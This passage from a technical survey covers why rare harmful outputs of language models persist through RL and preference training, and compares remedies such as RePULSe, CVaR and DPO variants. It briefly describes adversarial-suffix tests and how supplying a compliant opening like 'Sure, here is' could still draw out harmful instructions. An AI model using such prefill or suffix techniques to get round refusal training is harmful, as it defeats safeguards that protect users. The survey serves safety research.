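| 1 in 10,000 | 9.7% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 98 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 977 |

A run of 1,000 updates would meet the one-in-a-million behaviour about once.

The estimate is still correct on average. When the rare response does appear, it gets a full-sized push, and averaging over many batches gives the same factor of $p$ as in the reverse KL update. The push becomes weaker as it succeeds. Suppose that each response has its own logit, the harmless responses have settled, and the harmful response scores $d$ below the baseline. Without a KL penalty, each update lowers $\log p$ by about $\eta d p$ on average, so after $t$ updates

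$$\frac{1}{p_t} = \frac{1}{p_0} + \eta d \, t$$

With $\eta d = 1$, reducing the rate from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 updates, the next tenfold reduction takes 9,000, and the one after that takes 90,000. Each reduction needs the same number of harmful samples, but the model takes ten times as long to produce them as it did for the previous reduction.

GRPO has further problems because it compares responses within a small group. If seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth has a lower one, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth a score of about −2.6, however much worse it is. If all eight have the same reward, the group produces no update.

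Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this second problem in *Why2Speak*. They trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. On prompts where the model was confidently wrong, every sample chose the same action, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. The model's F1 score, averaged over the two actions, was 0.536 before training and 0.520 or 0.549 afterwards, depending on the reward, a change within the variation between runs. Increasing the usable gradient by an estimated five to ten times made no difference. The same would happen on an unusual prompt that nearly always produces a harmful answer. If 99% of answers to a prompt are harmful, all eight samples will be harmful 92% of the time.

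Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, observed a related failure with GRPO. They trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients, where it had to decide which findings to request before choosing a treatment. When they rewarded only the final decision, the average reward often rose even though the model failed on rare high-risk cases. In one such case, involving a patient with abdominal pain, the trained model acted after gathering one finding, while the ideal policy gathered four. When biased supervised data had left out the right behaviour for a rare case, reinforcement learning did not reliably restore it, even though the model could still sample the missing action. The diagnostic task's test set contained only two high-risk cases, so the size of the effect there is very uncertain.

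### How an unsampled response can still lose probability

Because probabilities sum to one, unsampled responses lose probability when sampled ones gain it. In a language model, this happens at each token. Suppose refusals start with "I" and harmful answers start with "Sure". If training raises the probability of "I" from 99% to 99.9%, answers with any other opening become ten times rarer, including harmful ones that the model never sampled.

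This effect also fades once nearly every sample is a refusal with about average reward, because $r - b$ is then close to zero and refusals stop gaining probability. It also lowers the probability of a rare harmless answer that starts with "Sure" as much as that of a dangerous one.

Generalisation can be more selective. If the model often produces mildly abusive text and very rarely produces threats, penalising the abuse may also suppress the threats, because the network represents the two similarly. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for this in preliminary tests with a small model. Penalising every output with a reward below −3 worked better for reducing outputs below −5 than penalising only those below −5. The wider penalty applied to more samples, and they suspect its effect generalised.

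How much shared parameters help reduce a rare harm depends on whether the reward model gives low scores to similar, more common harms. For a single false statement about a drug dose in an otherwise excellent answer, there may be no similar harms that are more common. Shared parameters can also have the opposite of the intended effect, as they did when DPO training on refusals increased compliance.

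### Training a second model to find bad outputs

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose, RePULSe, deliberately searches for low-reward outputs and trains the model against them. It starts by defining a distribution that favours such outputs:

$$\pi_{\text{low}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, e^{-\kappa \, r(x, y)}$$

This distribution resembles the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning with the sign of the reward reversed. The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly it favours bad outputs, and the factor $\pi_\theta$ concentrates it on text the current model might write.

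In the three-response example, A, B and the harmful response C have rewards of 2, 1 and −3. Suppose training has already reduced C to one in 100,000, while B is still at 39%. With $\kappa = 5$, C makes up more than 99.9% of $\pi_{\text{low}}$. Even at one in a billion it would make up about 55%. (In the experiments the best values of $\kappa$ were mostly between 5 and 30, depending on the scale of the rewards.)

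The formula defines this distribution but gives no practical way to sample from it. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the proposal $q_\xi$, to approximate the distribution. For each prompt, the proposal generates several responses, each weighted in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, e^{-\kappa r(x,y)} / q_\xi(y \mid x)$, which corrects for the difference between the proposal and $\pi_{\text{low}}$. The original model could serve as its own proposal, but the sampling problem would return, because weighting cannot recover responses that were never sampled.

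The model then follows the combined gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \big[ (r - b) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] \; - \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{low}}} \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The first term is ordinary REINFORCE, and the second is supervised training in reverse. If each response has its own logit, the second term lowers C's logit by $\alpha \, [\pi_{\text{low}}(C) - \pi_\theta(C)]$ times the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and C at one in 100,000, this is about 0.1 times the step size, compared with an average of about 0.00005 times the step size from the REINFORCE term. The second term is therefore roughly 2,000 times as strong, provided that the proposal finds C.

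The added term weakens once C becomes so rare that it drops out of $\pi_{\text{low}}$. This is an advantage over a plain penalty on log-probability, which could push a response down without limit. But $\pi_{\text{low}}$ always sums to one, so when a prompt has no bad outputs left, the model trains against the worst of the ordinary outputs instead. This may help explain why large values of $\alpha$ reduced average performance. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2.

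Zhao and colleagues first tried a more obvious loss, applying REINFORCE to the proposal's outputs with the average reward of those outputs as the baseline. This made the model worse because most of the responses were terrible, so the merely bad ones scored above average and training made them more likely. Best-of-N has the same problem when all $N$ samples are harmful.

### A mode-covering loss as a safety tool

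The proposal learns by minimising the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{low}} \,\|\, q_\xi)$. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction because they want the proposal to find as many kinds of bad output as possible. The same broad coverage makes offline supervised training look dangerous. With reverse KL, a proposal of limited capacity might produce only one kind of insult, and the model would then learn to avoid only that kind.

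Using the forward KL loss didn't guarantee coverage, however. The loss has to estimate an average over $\pi_{\text{low}}$ from the proposal's own samples. In a simple version, if those samples were all identical, the update made that response even more likely, so the proposal could narrow to a few outputs despite the mode-covering loss. The final version adds a term that cancels the update when all samples are the same. The two versions have the same gradient on average, but the simple one did worse in the larger experiments.

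### The DistilGPT2 experiment

To check whether ordinary reinforcement learning stalls, Zhao and colleagues needed to measure very small probabilities exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small model from 2019, on the single prompt "This man is a", using a toxicity classifier for the reward and limiting outputs to two tokens. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of about 20 listed tokens, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output by adding the chance of a listed first token to the chance of a listed second token after each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens.

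The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other samples for the same prompt. PPO and RLOO quickly reduced the probability of bad outputs, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower final probability. Average reward, measured on 500 samples, was nearly identical for all methods.

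The formula for $1/p_t$ predicts early progress followed by a plateau. With batches of 500, as in this experiment, a bad output with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in only about 5% of batches.

The setting is extremely simple, and without a KL penalty the trained model typically produced odd phrases near the end of training, such as "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to a quirk of the classifier. The proposal produced similar phrases with a vulgar second word. With a strong KL penalty, the model produced more natural phrases such as "college professor", and RePULSe still led to fewer bad outputs than a version of REINFORCE with extra penalties on low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

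Under a KL penalty, a model that produces bad outputs less often than the optimum of the KL-regularised objective must have a lower return. RePULSe is also subject to this trade-off, but it aims to give up less return for the same reduction in bad outputs.

### Larger models

The main experiments used two chat models and 20,000 training prompts, some of them adversarial. An output counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold, chosen so that most outputs under it were egregiously bad.

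| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM, 135 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Bad output | reward below −5 | reward below −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
| Test samples per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws two sets of samples at each step, one from the model and one from the proposal, so a step takes about twice as long. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore made two passes over the prompts instead of the baselines' four, and updated the model half as many times.

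In both settings, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs. In the smaller setting, the improvement appeared only where bad outputs were already less common. The most informative baseline used the same added loss but drew samples from the model itself instead of a learned proposal. RePULSe also outperformed this baseline, which suggests that the improvement came from the learned proposal and not just the added loss. RePULSe's lead was larger when all methods used the same number of updates.

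The bad outputs were not extremely rare. As a second measure of the tail, the paper reports the average return of the worst 0.01% of samples in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger one, which were chosen to match the reward thresholds. If bad outputs occurred at about those rates, each run of the smaller model would produce about five in its 50,000 test samples, and ten runs would produce about 50. That is enough to detect a twofold difference but not a small one. A behaviour that occurred once in a million samples would probably not appear at all.

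RePULSe also seemed to resist adversarial prompts better. The test optimised a ten-token suffix for each of ten harmful prompts, then drew 1,000 responses and counted the attack as successful if any of them was bad. This is weak evidence because the test used only ten prompts.

The compute-matched result depends on the standard methods having nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties, training converged more slowly, and baselines with four passes did far better than RePULSe with two. Zhao and colleagues still expect RePULSe to outperform the baselines given much more compute, but they haven't shown this for the larger models.

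The same reward model trained the policy, guided the search and decided which outputs counted as bad, so a harmful output that it scored highly would go undetected at every stage. The search is also harder in a model that is already well behaved, because the proposal may find too few bad outputs to learn from. Defining the target by the exponential formula helps, since even moderately bad outputs steer the proposal towards worse ones. A hard threshold worked less well, perhaps because it gives no signal until a sample falls below it. But even the exponential target would give no such guidance towards a rare harm surrounded by excellent answers. At scale, the proposal is also a security risk, because it is a model trained to write harmful text and someone could steal or leak it.

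### Penalising the worst tail

A simpler remedy is to make reinforcement learning maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the three-response example, removing C barely changes the average reward, but it raises CVaR from −3 to 1 at $\alpha = 1\%$.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a risk measure of this kind to language models. It argues that an objective or constraint based on averages lets very good responses offset toxic ones. Early training uses all the data so that the model learns to do the task well as well as avoid toxicity. The paper reports that the resulting models outperformed ordinary RLHF models both on toxic prompts and over all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety constraints on average harm and trains one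 model whose risk level users can adjust without retraining.

CVaR gives each harmful sample more weight but doesn't make harmful samples more frequent. A method that uses the worst 1% of 1,024 samples learns from about ten responses per batch. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses is still absent from 99% of batches. When it does appear, its push is up to about 100 times as strong, so the rate falls faster at first. But the average push is still proportional to $p$, so the same slowdown follows. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about wasted samples, and they regard the risk-averse method above as close to their baseline in which the model is its own proposal distribution.

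Changing the reward has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues show that when RePULSe draws its proposal samples from the model itself, its added loss is equivalent on average to subtracting a multiple of $e^{-\kappa r}$ from the reward, where the multiple varies by prompt. This makes very bad outputs score far worse, but the score has no direct effect on outputs the model never produces.

### Harmful examples collected by testers

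Developers can also look for harmful outputs before training and use them as negative examples. One way is red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a million responses, ordinary sampling would take about a billion responses to yield 1,000 examples. Testers who know what to look for may need far fewer.

These examples keep their advantage over fresh samples under a contrastive loss such as DPO, because a fixed dataset still contains the harmful output after the model has almost stopped producing it. Coverage is again the weakness, as Zhao and colleagues point out for DPO. They similarly note that unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular content, usually assumes that developers know that content in advance.

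Red-teaming mostly searches for prompts that provoke harm, while RePULSe searches for harmful responses to a given prompt. In the adversarial training methods that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the model being trained still writes the responses to those prompts, so if it usually refuses, harmful responses are still rarely sampled. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a proposal model to generate harmful responses to the prompts that red-teaming finds.

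### Weighting offline pairs by the current model

Several methods are designed to get the benefits of on-policy training from a fixed dataset by giving more weight to responses the current model is likely to write. For rare harms, this weighting can weaken the main advantage of offline negatives, which is that they can include harmful responses the model rarely samples.

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. Imagine sampling pairs from the current model indefinitely and keeping only those that appear in the preference dataset. Each pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities. Their weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by that product:

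$$-\,\mathbb{E} \Big[ w(y_w) \, w(y_l) \, \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big) \Big], \qquad w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The weights act as constants in each update, so the model can't reduce the loss by shrinking them. If the dispreferred response has become 1,000 times less likely, the pair's weight is 1,000 times smaller. WPO in this form would reproduce the slowdown of on-policy training even though the harmful example is still in the dataset.

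The practical version behaves differently. Products of many token probabilities are tiny and vary greatly, so Zhou and colleagues take the geometric mean over tokens:

$$w(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Making a response 1,000 times rarer now multiplies its weight by $1000^{-1/|y|}$. That is 0.93 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.50 for one of ten tokens and 0.001 for a single token. For long responses, WPO therefore keeps pushing down a harm that has already become rare, almost as DPO does.

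WPO's default version also divides each token's probability by the probability expected of a token sampled at that point, so that typical output from the model gets a weight of about 1. A 100-token harmful answer in the model's own style keeps a weight of about 0.89 if only its first word is improbable, at one in 100,000. If every token is 20 times less likely than a typical one, the weight is 0.05. WPO would therefore give little weight to text from testers that doesn't resemble the model's writing, but much more to examples in which one unlikely choice leads to harm.

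Models trained on UltraFeedback with WPO did better than those trained with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. For Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO. For Llama 3 8B, it was 33.8% with WPO and 28.2% with DPO. Zhou and colleagues also found that using the model's own outputs as the dispreferred responses mattered more than using them as the preferred ones. These results measure general quality, so they don't show how WPO's weights affect rare harms.

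Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, instead multiply the loss for each pair by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The weighted loss is meant to correct DPO's regularisation, which resembles a reverse KL penalty only while the trained model is close to the reference model. If the reference model generated the response pairs and both models can produce the same responses, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average. The weights start at 1, so the first training step is the same as in DPO. But each weight depends on the ratio of a whole response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, so a dispreferred response that becomes 1,000 times rarer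 loses 99.9% of its weight.

Large ratios make training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues describe clipping the weight to a maximum value. However, their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and a constant, which would set a minimum. A maximum leaves small weights unchanged, so the push against a dispreferred harmful response still fades as the response becomes rare, whereas a minimum would sustain that push however rare it became. They probably meant a maximum, since they wanted to avoid extreme values.

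The table compares the methods on one example, in which the probability of a harmful response falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the preferred response keeps its original probability, and every response has its own logit.

| Method | Source of harmful examples | Push remaining after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | current model | 0.1% |
| CVaR at a 1% risk level | current model | 0.1% of a stronger initial push |
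| RePULSe, $\kappa = 5$ | learned proposal | nearly 100%, if the proposal finds it |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | fixed dataset | 67% |
| WPO, $\beta = 0.1$, 100 tokens | fixed dataset | 62% |
| DPO with importance ratios, $\beta = 0.1$ | fixed dataset | 0.07% |

DPO's figure depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, only about 0.2% of its push would remain.

### How to measure a very rare behaviour

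Testing any of these predictions requires an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent samples and finds no harmful ones. If the true rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1 - p)^n$. The largest rate for which that probability is still at least 5% satisfies

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

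A thousand clean samples therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 clean samples. Comparing two training methods would take roughly 5 million samples from each model if one had a rate of one in 100,000 and the other had half that rate.

Those numbers assume a perfect classifier. If one in 100,000 outputs is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a million samples would produce about ten real cases and 1,000 false alarms. People would have to check the flagged outputs, and any harmful outputs the classifier missed would still go unnoticed.

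The forecasts of Jones and colleagues avoid some of this sampling by relying on a regularity in the most dangerous queries. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c \, n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $c$ and $k$ from the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The formula then predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could see this trend before the model produced any harmful response.

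When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query in misuse tests, their average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. For a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, it was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

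Most of these tests tracked one specific sentence, such as a particular instruction for making chlorine gas. This would be a poor way to compare training methods, because training could make the chosen sentence rarer and a paraphrase more common, as happens in likelihood displacement. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses to each query and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the word. None of the tests covered a change in the kinds of queries that users send.

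*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how to estimate the small chance that a random input makes a model choose a particular token. Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the token, then reweights them to get an unbiased estimate. Other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations without needing to find an input that triggers the token.

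Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared such methods on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety. The best earlier activation method recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so an event with probability one in 100 million could, for example, become eight steps that each have a 10% chance.

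When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method was more accurate than the earlier one in models with one and four layers, and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because its estimates were more cautious. All of these experiments used small transformers and single output tokens, so they are still far from estimating how often a chat model writes a dangerous paragraph.

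## Studies finding that on-policy training preserves more of the old model

On-policy training may also leave a rare harm in place because it changes a model less than supervised training does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) both found that when models were taught new tasks, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting of earlier abilities than supervised training did. If unwanted habits persist in the same way as useful skills, on-policy training would preserve them too.

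### How much each method forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning on the language tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. In the supervised runs, they trained the models to copy correct answers from other models, such as DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

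Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the study trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Supervised training improved the new task only while lowering scores on the old ones, most of all in maths, where even small gains came with substantial losses. The same trade-off appeared in supervised runs on the chemistry task with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

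Chen and colleagues used Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which also included a maths benchmark and two safety datasets. The supervised models learned from correct answers by Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the others, both in percentage points.

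| Model | Method | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Supervised | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
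| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

Some of these losses may be superficial. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that answered every question as if it were a number puzzle would get that score without having lost any knowledge. To check for deeper change, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's. On a scale where 1 means no change, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task.

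### Which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in its data, its negative gradient and often its KL penalty. To separate the first two, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

- GRPO, which is on-policy and has a negative gradient.
- "1–0 Reinforce", which trains on the model's own fresh correct answers and ignores the wrong ones.
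- Supervised training on a fixed dataset.
- SimPO, an offline contrastive method similar to DPO, with correct and incorrect answers from other models.

The two on-policy methods caused little forgetting, while the two offline methods, SimPO and supervised training, caused much more. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the data, not on the negative gradient. This contradicts a concurrent paper by Lai and colleagues, which reportedly credited reinforcement learning's advantage to its negative examples. The comparison of SimPO with supervised training is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two on-policy methods, because SimPO and supervised training have different losses. Subtracting the average reward, as in the on-policy comparison, makes the update less noisy but doesn't change it on average.

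Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty and got a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison within groups, usually learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little.

They also varied how often the model generated new training data. In "Self-SFT", the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones. It still forgot severely. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. In "Iterative-SFT", the model wrote new answers before each pass. This matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task, with little or no forgetting.

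Self-SFT trains offline on samples from the reference model, using a weighted likelihood with weight 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Training of this kind is suspected of preserving rare harms, but here it disrupted the rest of the model far more than on-policy training did.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point $\pi_0$ on the new task's prompts, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. They first tested this with a small network that labels images of handwritten digits. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as how much accuracy it lost on those pictures after further training on digits alone.

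In one supervised run, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. These labels were correct, but they forced the network to abandon other correct answers it already gave. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity, so the network could stay closer to its old behaviour. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings, and for 71% in the language models.

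They then chose supervised labels that kept the model as close as possible to its starting distribution while making every answer correct. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore preserve as much of the old model as reinforcement learning does, if its data are close enough to what the model already does.

They also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, policy gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds:

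$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,:\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] = 1} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

If the model can represent any distribution, the solution is Dymetman's "filtered model", the starting model without its failed responses.

The result matters when the reward doesn't detect a harm. Suppose a model answers a maths question correctly 40% of the time, correctly but with a dangerous aside 0.1% of the time, and wrongly 59.9% of the time. If the reward checks only the final answer, $\pi^\dagger$ produces the dangerous aside about 0.25% of the time, so training has made it more common.

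Ordinary gradient steps may not reach that policy. If each of the three kinds of answer is a single response with its own logit, the common correct answer gains faster than the rare one with the dangerous aside, because each update is proportional to the response's probability. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the answer with the dangerous aside has fallen to about 0.02%. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the ideal labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which also suggests that real training doesn't reach the theorem's solution. The theorem assumes that each update fits the filtered distribution almost exactly, and that the model belongs to a family that doesn't generally include neural networks.

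Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52, which would account for about 27% of the variation. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL divergence of 34.9 and an average loss of 0.9 points, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. These figures are rough estimates based on 100 examples and come from different prompts, but they don't fit a single curve.

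Self-SFT raises another difficulty because it should have forgotten very little. Its data are samples from the starting model with the wrong answers removed, so with unlimited samples its target would be $\pi^\dagger$ itself. It probably forgot more because five answers per prompt represent that distribution poorly, and repeated training fits those particular answers. Drawing fresh samples during training would prevent this.

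### When the old behaviour is missing from the target

Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why supervised training preserves less of the old model than on-policy training does. One might expect the opposite, because supervised training minimises forward KL, which is supposed to cover every mode, while reverse KL is supposed to concentrate on a few. In the simulation, the ideal model is a mixture of two bell curves. The old curve represents existing knowledge and has 75% of the probability, and the new curve represents the new task.

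The first model could form only one bell curve, which started near the old peak. By the time it had learned the new peak, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the usual account predicts. The second model had two curves, one near the old peak and one that had to move to reach the new peak. Forward KL reduced this model's overlap with the old peak by 0.12, while reverse KL left it largely intact.

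In the forward KL run, all the training examples came from the new peak. The model's second curve fit them better than its first, so training moved probability from the first curve to the second. With enough training, the old peak would disappear. In the reverse KL run, the model generated its own samples. Those near the old peak already matched the target and caused little change, while those from the second curve pushed that curve towards the new peak.

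The paper's wording is ambiguous, but the two runs probably had different targets, the whole mixture for reverse KL and the new peak alone for forward KL. The old peak could hardly have survived reverse KL training towards only the new peak, because samples far from the new peak would have incurred a huge penalty. If the forward KL examples had come from the whole mixture, three-quarters of them would have represented the old peak, and training would have preserved it.

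These results are compatible with the mode-covering account because the training data differ. In the lemma about weighted likelihood training, the data come from the reference model, so a harmful mode stays in the target unless its weight is zero. In supervised training on another model's answers to a new task, the data don't contain the old harmful mode, so the forward KL loss does not penalise losing it. The target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning includes everything the reference model could produce, with probabilities adjusted for reward.

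The simulation has other limitations. The forward KL run used a learning rate 15 times as high as the reverse KL run's, because at the lower rate it failed to learn the new peak. Reverse KL training also caused some forgetting when the new peak was further away. Finally, the simulation has no prompts, whereas a model's old skills mostly concern prompts outside the new training set. Raising the probability of a response to one prompt doesn't have to lower the probability of responses to another, so forgetting on those outside prompts must come through shared parameters.

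Shenfeld and colleagues show that one policy gradient step with a 0-or-1 reward is also a step on a forward KL divergence, whose target is the current model with its wrong answers removed. The two papers thus explain the same finding with opposite KL directions, so the direction, already disputed as an explanation of mode collapse, isn't essential here either. Both papers attribute the preservation of old abilities to the model's own fresh samples.

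### Training on the states a model visits

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) describes the difference between supervised and on-policy training in terms of the states each one trains on, rather than either divergence. A state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Supervised training teaches the next token in states taken from a dataset, some of which the model would rarely reach by itself, while on-policy training corrects the model in states it does reach.

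Nie also tested on-policy distillation to separate the source of the states from the source of the feedback. The student model writes the start of an answer, a teacher model continues it, and the student learns the continuation. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and measured forgetting with TruthfulQA and MMLU. "Drift" measures how much the wording of the model's output changed. The harsh supervised run used a high learning rate and five passes over the data.

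| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Mild supervised training | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 0.0096 |
| Harsh supervised training | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 0.0109 |
| Distillation from the harsh model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 0.0109 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 0.0110 |

The student did better than its damaged teacher on all three tests. The teacher, the student and the reinforcement learning model had drifted by nearly the same amount but forgot very different amounts, which is evidence that drift alone doesn't explain the forgetting. But a model given mild supervised training learned more than the reinforcement learning model and forgot no more, so offline training isn't always destructive. This was a small study of one model with a crude measure of drift, and Nie presents it as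 evidence for a hypothesis.

A harmful behaviour can become rare without disappearing. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues distinguish how often a model reaches a state from what it tends to do once there. Suppose a model used to begin its answers to dangerous requests with "Sure, here is" and then give instructions. On-policy training may teach it to begin with a refusal, so that it almost never produces the old opening. But its tendency to continue that opening with instructions may be unchanged, and someone who can supply the first words of the answer could still exploit it. A fixed dataset of refusals also lacks such openings unless developers deliberately include them.

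### From retained skills to retained harms

The studies of forgetting measured useful abilities, and Chen and colleagues used two safety datasets to test whether models kept their good behaviour. Neither tested whether models kept a harmful habit, so the claim that on-policy training also preserves harms is an inference. This inference is reasonable because training on maths problems provides no information about which of the model's other behaviours are worth keeping. It applies best to harms unrelated to the training prompts and rewards.

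The KL penalty provides a more specific argument. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence from the reference model into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big( Z_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, Z_\theta \big) + Z_{\text{ref}} \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{+} \big) + (1 - Z_{\text{ref}}) \, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}}^{-} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{-} \big)$$

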